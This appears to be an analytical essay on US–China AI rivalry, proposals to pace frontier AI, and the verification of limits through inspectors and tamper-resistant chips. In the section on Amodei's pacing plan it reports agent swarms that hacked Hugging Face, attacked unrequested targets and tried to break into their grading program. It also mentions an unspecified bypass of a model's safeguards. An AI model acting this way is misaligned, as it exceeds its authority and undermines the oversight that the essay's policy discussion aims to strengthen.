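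Patell and Guest consider stranger ideas for a more dangerous future. The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked someone, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Engineers could also design weapons that work only against an attacker, or systems that shut down American military data centres after an American first strike. The UN Security Council created a somewhat similar mechanism when it endorsed the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement. Sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism in 2025, and Russia and China disputed that the sanctions were valid. Automatic penalties do not settle arguments about whether someone has broken the rules. A weapon that works only against an attacker would also need a way to identify who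 started a war, and both sides would have reasons to feed it false information.

They think a believable promise of restraint would be very hard to make if rivals were confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it against them, though a large effort and new technology might achieve it. If rivals were less sure, several modest measures together might keep them from starting a war. They argue that governments should compare restraint with the alternatives, but do not claim that it is the best policy.

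By these standards, current American policy does little to reassure China. The 2025 National Security Strategy rejects global domination, but the White House gave up nothing by saying so. Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance is at least as prominent, and Chinese officials have no obvious reason to ignore it and believe the strategy instead.

### What each proposal asks of the leader and the follower

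| Proposal | What the leader must do | What the follower must do | When it is most likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual sabotage | Leave its projects exposed and stop short of a bid for monopoly | Watch closely, threaten believably and keep any attack limited | Projects are large and visible, and progress takes months or years |
| Rideout | Pay for backups and defences; stay calm after a rival's breakthrough | Build defences of its own and accept that it cannot stop the leader's project | New abilities take time to become weapons |
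| Resilient Equilibrium | Promise not to attack; avoid using AI to subjugate others | Make the same promise and keep close enough to feel safe | Progress is gradual and uneven |
| Restraint | Give up the option of destroying its rivals and let them check that it has done so | Accept a large gap in capability and live with some risk | Rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the leader would use it |

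Mutual sabotage (MAIM) gives the follower the most control, because the leader cannot win without its consent. Restraint gives the follower the least, because it has to give up its chance to stop the leader and rely on promises. Restraint is therefore attractive to the United States but hard for China to accept. MAIM is hard for the United States to accept, because it would have to leave expensive American projects open to Chinese attack.

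Resilience and restraint reinforce each other. A follower that can survive some aggression needs less assurance that it won't be attacked, and a leader with strong defences can more safely promise not to attack first. MAIM is hard to combine with either, because it requires data centres to stay exposed and rivals to keep threatening them. Combining partial versions of MAIM and the other two could be worse than committing to one approach. If an American project were half-protected, the United States might feel safe enough to try for superintelligence while the project was still exposed for long enough that China might attack it.

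If AI progress is gradual, defences and promises have time to work, and there is little reason to accept the dangers of mutual sabotage. If it is sudden, promises will be hardest to believe when they matter most. Sabotage might then be the only way to stop a monopoly, but the attacker would have to find and correctly identify the target within weeks. A policy that depended on this would be a gamble in a crisis, so governments have good reason to build resilience while rivals are still only months apart.

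They could also develop better ways to check what a rival is doing. Delaney recommends this to people on both sides of the argument over MAIM, since those who want to enforce limits need to know when a rival breaks them, and those who oppose sabotage want fewer attacks based on false alarms. Better checks would also make it easier for the United States to show that it was keeping a promise and for China to believe it.

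## Can rivals agree to slow down or to stay level?

In January 2026 Amodei thought it was impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped, but on 12 September he called for a slowdown. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) describes this as the first time an AI laboratory had committed to such measures without waiting for others, though the measures were modest. An agreement with China would be much harder to reach, because each government would need to know that the other was keeping it.

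### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He fears that this recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked into Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the program that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with equally bad motives could take over the whole internet.

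He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone and researchers could have learned little from them. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts much the same access as its employees. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
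- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need their governments' help, partly because competition law restricts such agreements.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and evaluators had started work at the company by November. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could confirm that an American company was keeping a promise to slow down, but they would learn nothing about a laboratory in Beijing.

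Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, still rejects a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes five principles for American legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
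- Government agencies or licensed testers examine frontier models, and the government can block their training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit prevents recursive self-improvement without human involvement.
- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

One possible speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a much better model to improve the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days. If each model took 90 days to build and depended on the one before, this wait would slow progress by about 13%. If AI cut the building time to 14 days, the same wait would halve the speed. The rule would therefore slow progress only a little now, but much more once AI greatly sped up its own development. However, a company could weaken the rule by using half-trained models for research.

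Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports many of these proposals but considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. He argues that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages other companies to race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

### Can American companies slow down and stay ahead?

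In May Anthropic wanted American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. A lead that long would allow Amodei's extra year or two for safety, but using that time would shrink or erase the lead. Scores on Epoch AI's index in November suggest that China needed about 14 months at the usual pace to match the best American model. A one-year American delay would therefore remove most of the lead, and a two-year delay would put China ahead.

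Amodei nevertheless says that the United States can keep its lead under coordinated pacing. This would require China to slow down as well, willingly or not. In Part 2 he relies on strong export controls, a block on remote access to data centres, better security and a crackdown on distillation to hold China back.

These measures would take time to work, because China would keep the chips it already owns and making copying harder widens a gap only gradually. They would do little about a swarm that might be dangerous within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's two aims make most sense in sequence, with the United States first widening its lead and then using it to improve safety. But Amodei's fears give him reason to start using the lead that way before it has grown much further.

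Some critics object to giving up any of the American lead. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win either by building the open-weight model that everyone else uses or by reaching superintelligence first. In his view, Amodei's plan threatens both. He says that the Chinese open-weight model Qwen had three billion downloads in six months, and that American developers would struggle to compete if rules required them to withdraw a dangerous model.

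Leavy is right that nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have copies. His concern about superintelligence is weaker, because a country that built it first would not benefit if it could not control it. Amodei wants more time to reduce that risk.

Chinese critics object that the plan still assumes American superiority. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to restrict China's chips, compute and models and openly seeks a wider American lead. The ministry treated one executive's essay as if it were government policy, but the objection is serious because China has little reason to help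 preserve a lead that Americans might later use against it.

Anthropic argues that a larger lead would help its efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. A larger lead might help if Chinese officials concluded that they could not win and wanted some influence over the leader. But they might equally refuse to sign anything until they had caught up.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

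American and Chinese officials discussed AI at trade talks shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the discussions as candid, in-depth and constructive. During the visit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

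Each government published its own account, and the two accounts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ even in what they call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but China's State Council still called it AI.

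| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November | Officials exchange views |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" | The governments set up a channel; the announcement does not say what they must report |
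| Military decisions | Bessent says both leaders want humans involved | Reuters quotes no Chinese official | No enforceable duty |

It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since the summit. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent said the two countries had launched it. That could mean a formal meeting or only the start of preparations. The day before, he had said the governments expected to exchange testing methods. Both governments had called the November session the "next" exchange, perhaps because they counted the September talks as the first.

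Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first spoke of "any military decisions" but later said only that no major military operation should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own targets during an operation approved by a general would break the first rule but not the second. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

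Neither the September announcement nor Bessent's account of Shenzhen limits how powerful a model either country may build. A government that ignored them would lose some trust but face no agreed penalty. The incident channel could prevent a war if it let one government explain that an attack came from a runaway AI system. But Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it.

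The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the United States to use the dialogue to develop joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

### Slowing down together

Two countries could slow down by agreeing on a speed limit or a ceiling, and the choice matters a great deal to the country that is behind. An equal speed limit would lengthen the American lead in months. The 14 months that China needed in November correspond to a gap of almost 17 points on Epoch AI's index. If both countries halved their speed, the gap in points would stay the same, but China would need well over two years to reach the current American level.

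If a ceiling kept both countries from going beyond today's best American model, China could reach parity in 14 months at the usual pace, but American companies would have to stop advancing until then. A compromise could let both countries keep advancing but hold the leader to a slower pace until the gap had closed.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It says the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to encourage a mutual agreement. Such a threat might get China to negotiate, but China can restrict trade too, as it did with rare earths.

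To check either kind of limit, inspectors would need to answer three questions:

- Are the known laboratories staying within the limit? Embedded evaluators could examine training runs, test finished models and see how much research the companies had handed over to AI.
- Is anyone training models in an undeclared data centre? Inspectors could follow chips from the factory to their owners, while intelligence agencies looked for suspicious buildings and power use.
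- Is either country using computers abroad? Cloud companies would have to report large customers, including those that split their work among several sites.

Inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating may also see enough to steal a company's methods. China and the United States would each be reluctant to let the other inspect its laboratories this closely. The governments could appoint inspectors from other countries, but those inspectors would still need access to the secrets.

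### A joint laboratory

The United States and China could share an AI laboratory instead of watching each other's best ones. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive. The two governments would have equal control and take equal shares of the profits as tax revenue. Both countries would get the laboratory's most powerful systems at the same time, so neither would have a brief advantage to exploit or a reason to attack before the other got ahead.

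Goldstein and Salib compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner with half a mile to go might reasonably continue if the opponent had not yet started, but two runners at the starting line should cancel the race. They also think each extension of a lead may be worth more than the last, so countries that are level gain the least from a little extra effort.

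This reasoning is compatible with models in which close rivals take the greatest risks. An agreement to stop is worth more when rivals are level, because the race is then more dangerous. By the same reasoning, the American incentive to join has weakened since 2025, because the American lead grew in late 2026 and the United States would have to give up that advantage for an equal share. China would gain more, but it might doubt that American companies would stop competing with the laboratory.

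The laboratory would have to remain the best in the world, because a secret national project that overtook it would end the balance. Goldstein and Salib think this would be easier to verify than a limit on every model, because inspectors could focus on the few projects large enough to compete. They cite New START, a treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces. Those inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine, which Goldstein and Salib take as a reason to reduce other tensions, including over Taiwan.

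They also assume that the most powerful systems need large and conspicuous facilities. This is less certain now that Kaplan has disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations each. About 16,000 H200 chips could finish a run of that size in six months, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November.

A secret project would also need compute for experiments and the methods that made the joint laboratory successful. The methods might be easy to get, because each country's researchers could take them home from the laboratory. Inspectors would therefore have to keep looking for secret data centres.

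### Chips that verify a limit

Chips could do some of the inspecting. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, describe a proposed technology called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would add a second processor to an AI chip and enclose both in a tamper-resistant case. The extra processor could confirm how much compute a training run had used without revealing the model or its data. It could also block work that broke an agreed rule, and disable the chip if someone tried to open the case.

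Each country would fear that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. To address this, each side could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock unless the two processors agreed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10%. The two sides would still need a case that both trusted, perhaps one side's case inside the other's.

They list seven ways to preserve a balance of power. Some need special chips, while others need only inspectors or good records of where chips are:

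| Measure | What each side must verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit training | The size of models, the data and the compute used | Better algorithms achieve more with the same inputs |
| Limit total compute | The number of chips in data centres | Algorithms still improve |
| Limit capabilities | Results of tests | Tests must resist cheating, and a country with more chips can still run more copies |
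| Share the best models | Each rival has working access | Automatic sharing may need a trusted third party |
| Give rivals a veto | Each can stop the other's chips or largest projects | A veto over particular projects is hard to design |
| Build AI only in a joint project | Nobody is doing frontier work elsewhere | Governments may refuse to share control |
| Limit armed forces | The number of drones and other weapons | Civilian drones may have military uses, and cyberattacks need no new weapons |

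A veto would work somewhat like mutual sabotage, but without physical destruction. A chip might need a new licence every month to keep running, and rivals could withhold it if the leader went too far. Aarne and Petrie do not expect governments to use this power regularly. Its main purpose would be to give the follower leverage to demand a slowdown or a share of the technology. But it could also help a government blackmail its rival, so both sides would need to trust the rules for using it.

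If a leader refused to accept parity, it could make a narrower promise not to threaten other countries' nuclear deterrents or build powerful new offensive weapons. Verifying this promise might eventually require rivals to monitor the leader's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a rival could discover a new threat only after falling too far behind to catch up.

The chips would need inspection as well. Suppose examiners test one in every 1,000 chips in detail, and a factory secretly alters 1,000 of them. The chance that at least one altered chip reaches the examiners is:

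1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%

The test would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the cheating if 100 chips were altered, but almost a 100% chance if the 16,000 needed for the secret training run were. This makes large-scale cheating at the factory risky, but the test would miss ordinary chips bought before the agreement and chips altered later. A thief might also need only one compromised chip to steal a model. Governments would therefore have to register or replace old AI chips and keep looking for secret data centres, which they could not do quickly.

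### How quickly would inspectors need to notice cheating?

Suppose the United States and China are level and agree to halve their progress on Epoch AI's index from 14 points a year to 7. One of them secretly continues at full speed. After six months it has gained 7 points and its rival 3.5, so it leads by 3.5 points, or three months of progress at full speed. A government might decide that such a small lead is not worth the risk of losing the agreement.

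Cheating would pay much better if progress were faster. Suppose the balance can survive a gap of up to 7 points, and the honest country needs two months to confirm a violation and respond. Inspectors would then have this much time:

time to notice = (7 ÷ (cheater's points a year − 7)) years − 2 months

The last row of the table below uses the same approach but has the cheater speed up as AI takes over more research. In the middle row, the cheater moves at roughly the pace of American companies between June and November 2026.

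| Cheater's pace | Advantage after six months | Time until the gap reaches 7 points | Time inspectors have to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 3.5 points | 12 months | 10 months |
| 28 points a year | 10.5 points | 4 months | 2 months |
| 28 points a year, doubling every three months | About 27 points | Under 3 months | About 3 weeks |

If inspectors visited once a month and had a 50% chance of finding the secret project each time, they would almost certainly find it within ten months. Within two months, their chance would be 75%. If the cheater needed only three weeks to break the balance, it might do so before they arrived. An agreement on fast-moving AI would therefore need permanent evaluators or chips that reported continuously. The incident channel could not replace them, because it carries only what a government chooses to tell its rival.

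The honest country could make cheating less attractive by keeping its own research ready to resume at full speed. It could also gain time by agreeing to limits before AI can do most research by itself, because a cheater would first have to build that ability in secret. But if Amodei is right that self-improvement has already begun, the two governments have less time to prepare inspections than the usual pace of progress suggests.

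## Does China want to lead, or to prevent American hegemony?

A government wants to know whether a rival would be content with a balance before accepting one itself. The Chinese government's statements are mixed. Its domestic plans aim to make China a world leader in AI, but in speeches to foreigners it condemns the idea that any one country should dominate.

### Plans at home

China's cabinet, the State Council, set the country's best-known AI goal in July 2017. Its plan, translated by DigiChina as *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), was for China to keep up with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It wanted a "first-mover advantage" and the "commanding heights" of AI technology. The State Council also wanted to use AI for national defence and for "social governance",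 which included noticing changes in the public's mood early enough to keep society stable.

A country can be the main centre of AI research without being dominant. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* found "vagaries and grandiose ambitions" in the plan, but also real signals. China may already have met one of its targets. The State Council wanted core AI industries to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and in July 2026 Xi said in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* that the "core smart economy industries" were worth at least that much, though the two categories may not be identical.

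Later plans put more weight on using AI. Under the AI Plus initiative of August 2025, the State Council wants smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's CSET.

China's current five-year plan, which runs until 2030, combines ambition with fear. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, warns that "hegemony and power politics pose greater threats" and calls for China to gain the "strategic initiative in fierce international competition". In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. He also sees striking similarities to Trump's AI Action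 Plan. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and support open models despite the risks.

### Speeches abroad

Chinese diplomats talk more about equality. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It does not name the United States, but the American chip controls were a year old by then. China has since described such controls as attempts to maintain "technological hegemony", according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*.

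Chinese officials used this language more often in 2026. In June a foreign ministry spokesperson said AI "should not be owned by major countries", according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). China is a major country too, so the principle would also rule out a Chinese monopoly. In July Xi said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and objected to governments stretching the idea of national security too far. In August the foreign ministry condemned "camp-based confrontation", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). It was responding to a report that the United States planned to tell members of its AI Opportunity Partnership that they could not also belong to initiatives that duplicated it.

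On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation (Cao, 2025, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*), which China later founded. The conference where he spoke published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) the same day. The plan covers computing infrastructure, shared data, open-source software and help for poorer countries. It does not mention Li's organisation, and it treats the United Nations as the main channel for closing the digital divide.

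A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement creating the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the signatories. The UN secretary-general attended, but Caixin Global (2026) reports that WAICO is outside the UN system and sees in it an ambition to lead on global standards. The day after the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, as well as AI application centres run with regional groups such as the African Union.

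WAICO could help prevent American hegemony by giving its members another source of training and technology. It could also make them dependent on China, which hosts it and has far more AI expertise than most of the other founders. A good test of whether WAICO is more than an instrument of Chinese influence will be whether its members can adopt technical standards that disadvantage Chinese companies.

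### How the words compare with conduct

#### Chips

China's effort to develop its own chips fits well with its complaints about coercion. The five-year plan calls for an "independent, controllable" set of hardware and software, and the government is using public money to create demand for it. Charles Sun, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, says the finance ministry has proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when officials compare bids. A Chinese server priced at 120 would then count as 96 and beat a foreign one at 100. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay up to 50% less for electricity. The Chinese developer Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the plan was final because it needed compatibility to win large government contracts.

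The government is also trying to get more out of the chips China already has. Kendra Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium China, says that many state bodies run their own small data centres, which compete for scarce chips and use them inefficiently. The government plans to move more of this work to large cloud companies and send jobs to data centres with spare capacity. A country short of chips would do this whether it wanted to lead the world or only to maintain services such as hospitals.

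#### Open-weight models

Releasing models openly suits a country that is short of chips, because a Chinese company that can't serve the whole world from its own data centres can let foreigners run its models on theirs. Charles Sun calls DeepSeek's decision to give away R1 a commercial bet that also serves the state's goals. The government wants to build on such releases. In its plan for AI in manufacturing, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, it aims for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

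China's policy of openly releasing AI models limits its power over other countries more than any of its other policies, because it cannot take back a model that foreigners have downloaded. But China could still gain influence if the models worked best on Huawei's chips, or if customers depended on Chinese companies for updates.

Openness may also be temporary. Chorzempa notes that the five-year plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to move towards closed models. A developer that is behind gains users by giving its model away, but it might earn more by selling access once it has caught up. The export controls China proposed in October would also give the government more say over closed models than open ones.

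#### Military and domestic control

Chinese officials use the word "intelligentization" for building AI into the armed forces. According to the defence publisher Janes, the five-year plan makes this a priority and emphasises autonomous systems. The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that the plan also includes a "green channel" for putting scientific advances to military use. The 2023 initiative asks major powers to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI, which they could do while still building a lot of it.

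At home, the Chinese authorities have run campaigns since 2016 against online misinformation and other content they disapprove of, and are tightening oversight of platforms' algorithms. Abroad, China wants to sell more data centres and "smart city" systems, which can include surveillance. Under the 2023 initiative, suppliers must respect foreign countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. A Chinese company could help a foreign government watch its critics and still meet both requirements. China's opposition to hegemony is meant to protect states from other states, and gives little protection to citizens who fear their own government.

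The rare-earth rules China announced in October 2025 were the kind of coercive measure its diplomats condemn. Chinese officials could fairly call them a response to American restrictions, but the rules still suggest that China will use such leverage when it has it.

### The case that China seeks primacy

On this reading, Chinese leaders want to replace the United States as the leading power and talk about equality to win support until they can. The first piece of evidence is the 2017 plan, which came five years before the American chip controls. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, traces China's emphasis on home-grown innovation back to 2006. It believes Chinese leaders want both leadership and independence, including global supply chains under Chinese control and a larger role in writing the world's rules.

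Chinese planners have also become more confident. The researcher Meicen Sun says in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) that their main aim five years ago was to avoid falling too far behind the United States.

Foreign analysts interpret the five-year plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" in technology differently. MIT FutureTech presents the measures as support for a bid to become a global leader, while the Congressional Research Service says they are meant to reduce reliance on foreign technology. Both could be right, since a country that can make everything it needs is also better placed to lead. But large countries commonly want to be the best at a technology, and this does not prove that they want to rule others. None of these Chinese documents sets a goal of leading by so much that nobody else could catch up.

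### The case that China wants to be safe from coercion

A Chinese government that only wanted security would still try to make its own chips, strengthen its armed forces and find friends abroad. The best evidence that China only wants security is how its policy changed after the United States restricted chip sales. Paul Triolo, of the Asia Society, points out that the previous five-year plan, written before those restrictions, treated chips and AI as part of ordinary modernisation. The new plan focuses much more on removing bottlenecks and keeping control of critical technologies. China's reluctance to import Nvidia's H200 chips also supports this reading.

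In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian, an international relations scholar at Peking University, describes how fear drives both countries. Each sees the other's new military AI as pressure and spends at least as much to catch up. They could "win the race but lose security". The danger is greatest for the country with the weaker nuclear deterrent. If AI helped its rival find its missiles, that country might feel it had to use them or lose them.

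Qi thinks China and the United States both hope to use AI to change the status quo in their favour, not just to preserve it, which makes the problem worse than a security dilemma. Qi recommends an emergency channel used only to establish whether a dangerous incident is real, local, faked or spreading, with arguments about blame left for later.

### The case that China mainly wants to use AI

A third group of observers thinks the Chinese government cares most about factories, public services and economic growth, and doubts that superintelligence is near. The AI Plus targets support this view, as does *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (Xi, 2026), which describes China as a "super-sized innovation testing ground" for robots, self-driving cars and delivery drones. Robotaxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities but have permission for commercial service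 in only six American ones, according to the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang. She credits Chinese regulators with creating zones where companies could test the cars before the law was ready for them.

AGI gets little attention in the official documents. The writer Johanna Costigan found no mention of it in the government's 2026 work report and only a modest one in the five-year plan, which encourages researchers to explore paths towards it. The Chinese term for AGI also means "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine with a human-like mind.

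*China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) describes a talk in Tokyo by an AI expert from a leading Chinese university. The expert said that large Chinese companies were pursuing AGI but that the idea was not driving Communist Party policy. The expert added that hundreds of smaller companies were competing to build products with immediate uses, such as robots for manufacturing. This is one unnamed academic's view, but it agrees with Delaney, who thinks influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

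Some evidence supports the opposite view. DeepSeek's chief executive has said he wants to build AGI, and the five-year plan includes studies of whether to build extremely large computing clusters. The plan also dates from March 2026, before the rapid American progress of the summer and autumn. By July, Xi was asking how people should "get along with thinking machines" and calling for measures to prevent a loss of control.

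Wide use of AI could also lead to primacy. If Ding is right about how great powers rise, a government that put AI in every factory might overtake the United States without having the best model. We can learn more from this reading about how China is competing than about what it would do if it won.

### Which reading fits best?

Most of China's conduct is weak evidence of its aims because it would be likely under more than one of them. Suppose an American official thinks China is equally likely to want primacy or only safety from coercion. Suppose also that China would have a 95% chance of building its own chip industry if it wanted primacy, and a 90% chance if it wanted only safety. Seeing new chip factories should then raise the official's estimate of the chance that China wants primacy from 50% to only about 51%.

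Some future events would be stronger evidence of what China wants. Suppose Chinese models overtook American ones and the government then stopped companies from publishing their models. If that were 60% likely if China wants primacy and 20% likely if it wants safety, the official's estimate that China wants primacy should rise to 75%. The estimate should fall if China kept publishing its best models after it no longer needed to, or accepted limits on how it could use a lead.

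For now, China's desire for safety best explains its chip policy, and its emphasis on economic use best explains its AI spending. China also wants to lead, and wanted to before the American controls began. But that ambition does not show that China would try to impose its rules through AI, and its leaders may not have decided what they would do if they took the lead. Chinese companies, generals and economic planners may also want different things.

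### Why the answer matters

| What China mainly wants | Likely effect of an American bid for dominance | Likely effect of parity |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy | Delays China without changing its aim | A stage on the way to a Chinese lead |
| Safety from coercion | Confirms China's fears and gives it a reason to race | Acceptable if China can check that it is real |
| Economic use | Little at first, then perhaps a sudden race | Tolerable, with more competition over industry and exports |

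If China wants safety, an American attempt to get far ahead could produce the race it was meant to prevent. American chip controls have partly had this effect by giving China more reason to build a rival chip industry. They have not yet produced a Chinese crash programme for superintelligence, at least not a public one. Chinese officials may not believe such a programme would work, or may lack the chips for it.

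If China wants primacy, it might keep an agreement on parity only until it is strong enough to demand more. This is Powell's commitment problem, and it would favour keeping an American lead or building defences that do not depend on Chinese promises. An American bid for dominance would still be unsafe, because a China that wanted to lead would fear American superintelligence at least as much as one that wanted to be left alone.

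If Chinese officials doubt that superintelligence is near, the calm may not last. Delaney warns that they could be caught unprepared if language models did lead to it. They would then have to decide quickly whether to race, negotiate or attack, with little experience of discussing these options with the United States. An American government that mistook their lack of interest for acceptance of its lead could also be caught unprepared.

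## How can other states avoid depending on one AI power?

Most governments will never have the world's best AI model, whatever the United States and China decide. They need a way to use other countries' AI without having to do what those countries want. Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how the technology develops. Many governments now say they want AI sovereignty, or control over the AI their country relies on. But a country can control some layers of the AI stack and still depend on foreign suppliers for the others.

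### How dependence becomes control

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, though the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

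The controls lasted less than three weeks. The Commerce Department lifted them after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department can reimpose them if circumstances change. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the British member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals in Britain had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off.

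The immediate economic damage from the cut-off was probably small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that a comparable OpenAI model remained available and that European public services did not yet depend heavily on American models. A later cut-off could do much more damage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) predicts that switching will become harder as data builds up inside one company's systems and workers learn skills that are useful only on its platform.

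A supplier can also change its terms. In March 2026 Anthropic tightened the limits on paying customers at busy times because it was short of compute. When it released Fable, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help catch misuse. Both changes had reasonable purposes, but a hospital that depended on the model would have had to accept them. The supplier's government may also demand to see the stored data. Models reflect their developers' values, so a school that adopts a Chinese model may also adopt China's limits on political discussion.

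In October 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt compared this kind of power to an empire. Their *Foreign Affairs* essay, which 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) presents in Chinese, argues that nineteenth-century Britain owed its strength less to territory than to control of bottlenecks such as coaling stations, the Suez Canal, telegraph cables and London's banks. The United States and China can now similarly open or close access to chips, minerals and models. Poorer countries supply the minerals, and people in Kenya and the Philippines label training data for a few dollars an hour. These countries then buy the finished product from the imperial centre at a higher price.

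The comparison with empire explains the power of bottlenecks well, but it is less accurate about consent. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt define an empire as rule over distant people without their explicit agreement, whereas most foreign customers chose American AI and can still stop using it. The comparison becomes more accurate as leaving gets harder.

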